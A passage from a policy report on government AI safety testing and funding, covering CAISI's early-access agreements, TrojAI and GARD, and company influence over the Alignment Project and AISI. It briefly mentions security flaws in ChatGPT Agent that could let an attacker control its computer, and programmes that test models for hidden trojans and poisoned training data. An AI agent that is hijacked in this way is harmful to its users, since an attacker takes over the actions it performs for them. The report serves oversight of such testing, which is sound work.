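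These agreements give government researchers early access to the models that people will use, which GARD and TrojAI couldn't offer. OpenAI has said that in 2025 CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. A university team without early access would have had to look for the flaws after release, when criminals could look for them too.

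The agreements are between CAISI and individual companies, so academics have no automatic part in them, and the public may hear about a result only if the company describes it. CAISI released a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, before it stopped publishing its research, but it didn't need DeepSeek's consent because anyone could download those models.

NIST has housed CAISI and also ran TrojAI's tests, and the two projects show how hard it is to make testing both open and relevant. NIST could publish TrojAI's models with their answers because it owned them, but hardly anyone would use those models outside research. CAISI tests models that millions of people may use, but it can't release them. A useful compromise would be to publish the test methods and overall results, and let university researchers apply to join the tests.

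### Company influence on shared programmes

Pooling money from several sources gives researchers some protection. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. If OpenAI withdrew, the project would still have more than it started with, so a grant-holder who criticises OpenAI has less to fear than someone whose whole salary comes from the company. A public body that runs a fund can also support work that no company would choose.

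The Alignment Project's rules could let donors favour particular work. *The Alignment Project*, the government's page for applicants, says that partners may consider funding projects above the normal limit. This could help a project that needs millions of pounds, but it could also mean that the largest projects go ahead only if a company finds them useful. Publishing which partner paid for each project would let readers check whether this has happened.

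AISI's position is awkward because Anthropic and OpenAI help to fund its project and also decide whether it can test their models early. The dispute over British access showed that companies can withhold models. An official who worries about losing access to a developer's next model might hesitate to support a study that embarrasses that developer. There is no evidence that this has affected a grant. Still, a separate body that doesn't need access to the models, such as a research council, could choose the projects instead.

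Government agencies also have agendas that limit what their programmes study. IARPA concentrated on inspecting finished models because intelligence agencies often can't see how a model was trained. It mostly left out ways to find malicious documents in training data. DARPA excluded privacy from GARD. These were reasonable limits for each programme, but researchers who wanted to work on the excluded questions had to find money elsewhere.

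Companies had the least chance to influence results in GARD, TrojAI and the AI Cyber Challenge, where someone else ran the tests and much of the work became public. They have more chance to influence which questions are funded. Independent testing can't correct for that, so governments need to set aside some money for questions the companies didn't help choose.
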